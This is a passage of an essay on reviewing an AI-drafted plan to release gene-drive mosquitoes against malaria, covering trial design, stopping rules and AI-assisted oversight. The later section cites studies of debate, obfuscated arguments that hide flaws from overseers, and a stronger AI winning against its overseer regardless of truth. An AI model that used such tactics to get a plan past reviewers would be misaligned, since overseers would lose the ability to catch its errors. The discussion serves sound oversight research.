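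People may object for reasons that biological results can't settle. The Independent (Uganda) reports that critics accused researchers of "medical colonialism" after an earlier release of sterile males in Burkina Faso, although the trial caused no visible ecological harm. Mosquitoes with a gene drive would also cross borders and could spread it to countries that had refused the plan, so a vote in each host country wouldn't be enough.

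### A fair pilot for something that spreads by itself

A trial release of a self-sustaining drive isn't a pilot if the drive can reach the rest of the continent. It may spread before the results come in, and the committee could then no longer decide whether to allow a wider release.

A trial on an isolated island would be a compromise, and Annobón might be suitable. Scientists could measure how quickly the drive spreads, whether resistance appears and what happens to other animals. But the plan is more likely to succeed on an island with few mosquito species, so success there would be weak evidence that it would work in a mainland district with four or five.

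The committee can test the most doubtful assumption without using a drive. It could release self-limiting mosquitoes for two or three seasons in a savanna district like Garki, with intense transmission and several mosquito species, and compare the results with similar districts nearby where none were released. If the target species almost disappeared and malaria hardly changed, a drive against the same species would fail in that district too. If malaria fell sharply, the island trial would be worth running next. The district trial would have to cover an area large enough to limit how many mosquitoes fly in from outside, which might make it expensive.

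Under this arrangement, nobody would have tested a self-sustaining drive in the hardest conditions before the first mainland release. Even the most careful trials would leave some uncertainty about resistance.

### What can stop the plan, and who measures it

A stopping rule can end a spraying campaign partway through, but a self-sustaining drive may keep spreading after releases stop, so the committee has to apply its rules before each release. For instance, it might rule out an island trial if the target species falls by 90% in the hard district but infections among children fall by less than half. It might also rule out any mainland release if a gene that resists the drive and still functions becomes more common on the island for three generations in a row.

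The drive is the main part of the plan that nobody could undo. Scientists might release mosquitoes that resist it, but the committee shouldn't count on a remedy that has never worked outdoors. People would also lose some of their immunity to malaria, as they do after years of spraying. The ecological risk is harder to judge. China's sparrow campaign is a warning, but it removed birds that ate large numbers of insects, whereas this plan would leave many other mosquito species alive. Ecologists should find out what eats *Anopheles gambiae* in several regions before anyone removes it.

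Permanence is also the plan's greatest attraction. Weakened control programmes contributed to most past resurgences of malaria, but a gene drive would keep working even if donors lost interest or a war closed the clinics. An overseer who counts permanence only as a risk overlooks this benefit.

Neither the AI system nor the mosquitoes' developers should collect the results. Think Global Health recommends that developers supply the mosquitoes and safety data, while independent African-led groups run the trials under national authorities. These groups would need to count mosquitoes and infections before the first release, which has become harder because aid cuts have forced countries to cancel or postpone most planned malaria surveys. The groups would also need a quick test for the drive in the field. *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test*, from July 2026, sets out what such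 a test should do.

### Approval, a smaller trial or refusal

The table shows how different answers would lead to different decisions.

| Question | Supports approval | Supports a smaller trial | Supports refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target species cause enough transmission? | Surveys show that it does in nearly every region | It does in some regions, or nobody has measured it | It does not in most regions |
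| Can the target resist? | Large wild samples contain no working resistant gene, and a second tool is ready | Only cage results exist | Resistance is already common |
| Who agrees? | Every country that the drive could reach | The host country and villages, for a self-limiting strain | A country in the drive's path objects |
| What happened in the hard district? | Malaria fell sharply | Nobody has tried it | Malaria continued without the target species |
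| Who holds the data? | Independent teams with several years of earlier records | Independent teams that are starting to collect records | The developer or the AI system |

Based on the evidence available in late 2026, the committee should refuse the eight-year plan, because no row of the table yet supports full approval. It should approve the surveys, and also a self-limiting trial if a country and its villages want one.

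Refusing or delaying a plan that might end malaria gives up possible benefits. But suppose this plan has a 25% chance of success and would bring 20 years of benefits before something better replaced it. A two-year trial would give up a tenth of those benefits, and would make up for the loss if it raised the chance of success to about 28%. A trial that could reveal the wrong target species or a resistant gene would probably raise it by much more.

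### Help for reviewers who could not have written the plan

The committee didn't need to know much genetics to find the problem with the timetable. Other faults might be too technical for its members to find alone, but AI systems can help. Several methods for using them this way have experimental support, though most of the experiments used models that are now old and tasks much simpler than this plan.

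One method is debate, in which one AI system argues for the plan and another against it. Judging between two arguments may be easier than constructing either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge disputed factual claims about covid-19 and the climate. Some talked to one AI adviser and others to two advisers arguing opposite sides. Debate improved accuracy by 4% to 10% compared with a single adviser. It helped people with mainstream views most, but also helped some sceptics correct their mistakes.

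Debate can fail when an argument is so long that nobody can find the flaw in it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the proposer presents a simulation with 2,000 steps, and the opponent knows that simulations like this usually fail but can't say which step is wrong. The proposer can confidently defend every step the opponent picks, so the opponent seems vague to the committee. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in which one system divides a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. They prove that honesty can win under certain conditions, one of which is that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A real plan may not meet that condition. Until someone shows that it does, the committee should treat a doubt that nobody can trace to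 a specific step as a reason for a field test rather than award the point to the proposer.

A much stronger AI system might also win against its overseer whether or not it is right. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games between AI systems and their overseers. They calculated that if the overseen system were 400 Elo points stronger, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other three games. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would score about 91% of the points.

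An AI critic has the narrower job of finding faults. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked models to find 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction, spread across 83 scientific papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only about one in 16 of the faults it reported was among the known errors. Today's models are far more capable and should do better, but the experiment shows two ways a critic can fail. It can miss errors, which gives the committee false reassurance, or raise so many false alarms that the committee learns to ignore it. The committee should ask for a few objections, each with a check that a person can carry out in a day.

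Breaking the plan into small parts makes such checks easier. Without such checks, even a model that gets 99.9% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had AI models solve a puzzle that involves moving 20 discs between three pegs and takes more than a million moves. Each model call decided only one move, several calls voted on each move, and the system finished without a mistake.

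But the researchers already knew how to divide the puzzle, and every move followed the same rules. Nobody can divide the problem of malaria in Africa so neatly. The reviewers might confirm the drive's inheritance rate, the number of release sites and the cost of each mosquito, and still approve a plan that omits *Anopheles stephensi*. Someone also has to check whether all the parts together would end malaria.

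The committee can also ask other AI systems for plans. It should give them the goal and the data but not the proposal, because a system that has seen the proposal is likely to improve it rather than devise a different plan. If one recommends spending the money on nets and vaccines instead, the committee can examine how the assumptions behind the two plans differ.

Agreement between the systems would be less informative. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree about 33% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. A plan by a malariologist who hasn't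 consulted any of these systems might therefore add more than a fifth AI plan would.

Finally, the committee can require forecasts that it can score before the vote. Suppose the system makes 30 unrelated forecasts for the coming year, such as which species a survey will find in a district, and gives each a 90% chance of being right. The committee decides in advance to distrust the system if seven or more turn out wrong. A well-calibrated system would have about a 3% chance of failing this test, while one that was right 70% of the time would have about an 84% chance.

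There is some evidence that AI systems can learn to forecast which approach will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with a specially trained system at picking which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. On language processing ideas, the system was right 64% of the time and the experts 49%. Leading general-purpose models did no better than guessing. A committee could use a similarly trained system to compare malaria plans, but a malaria plan takes years, while research experiments give results within weeks.

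Early forecasts can also come true for a plan that later fails. The polio vaccine switch went well for about two years before the outbreaks grew. A gene drive might spread as forecast in its first year while a resistant gene was still too rare to notice.

An overseer can sometimes test an AI system's advice by not following it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a factory operator who gets an AI warning that a pump is about to fail. She keeps a spare pump ready and leaves the old one running to see whether the warning was right. If the AI forecasts that malaria will return to a district unless it is sprayed, the health ministries could similarly hold off spraying, provided they have a team ready to spray at the first local case.

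### Planning advice from the polio evaluation

Molodecky and Sutter, who evaluated the failed polio vaccine switch of 2016, recommend that for the next withdrawal the programme commission a plan B from "critical voices", define success and failure beforehand, and decide what it will do if the withdrawal fails. It should review progress every three months and make a final judgement at the end of the second year.

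Asking critics for a plan B is useful because they have to say what they would do instead. For the gene drive, the committee could give a group of sceptical ecologists and malariologists a tenth of the planning budget and the same goal. Their plan might show the committee that existing tools would save more lives than the gene drive by year eight, or that malaria can't be brought near zero without a new tool.

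The evaluators' timetable needs adjusting. A final judgement after two years would have been too early for the 2016 switch, which still seemed to be working at that point. For a gene drive, reviews every three months might be too infrequent at first, because the drive in the earlier calculation went from 28% to 72% of gene copies in two generations, or about ten weeks. The committee should review a release monthly while the drive is spreading, then keep checking for resistance for many years.

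Molodecky and Sutter also insist that people should judge the switch "on outcome and not on effort". The AI system should therefore define success as a target number of malaria infections by a certain date. The number of mosquitoes released, or the share of them carrying the drive, would measure only the spread of the tool.

### Whether such a review is worth the trouble

People die of malaria while a review like this goes on. Most of the delay comes from the field trials, which take years, but developers would need most of those trials anyway to get permission for a release. The committee could check the timetable in an afternoon and ask for species surveys in the same week. Where a measure is easy to reverse, such as handing out a new kind of net, the committee can skip most of the questions and compare districts during the rollout.

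People with a stake in the plan could also bias the review. The company that built the AI system might choose the critics, or a minister might appoint reviewers who want the project's money. Opponents can bias it too. Think Global Health complains that some campaigners describe the risks of gene drives vividly and ignore the risks of doing nothing. It helps if no group both writes the plan and picks its reviewers. Publishing each answer with the reviewer's reasons would also make biased answers easier to spot. Paid reviewers can be frank. The polio initiative commissioned Molodecky and Sutter, who told it that the switch had failed and that it needed at least five more years of maximal effort before the next withdrawal. But they wrote this eight years after the switch, when the facts were hard to dispute. Reviewers may find it much harder to be frank about a popular plan that hasn't started.

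The greater danger is probably that the review becomes a ritual. The polio switch also had a long list of conditions, and early evaluators wrongly judged that the programme had met most of them. People can complete a form without intending to let any answer change the decision. The committee should therefore write down, before it sees the evidence, which answer to each question would make it refuse. It also needs the legal power to refuse. Herrmann calls the powers of review and intervention "inseparable", and a committee that can only comment will soon stop looking for problems.

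The committee can also test its reviewers. Occasionally, someone outside the group adds a fatal flaw to a plan, such as a target species that causes only half of the transmission, and records how many reviewers find it. If most of them approve the altered plan, their approval of the real one is very weak evidence that it is sound.
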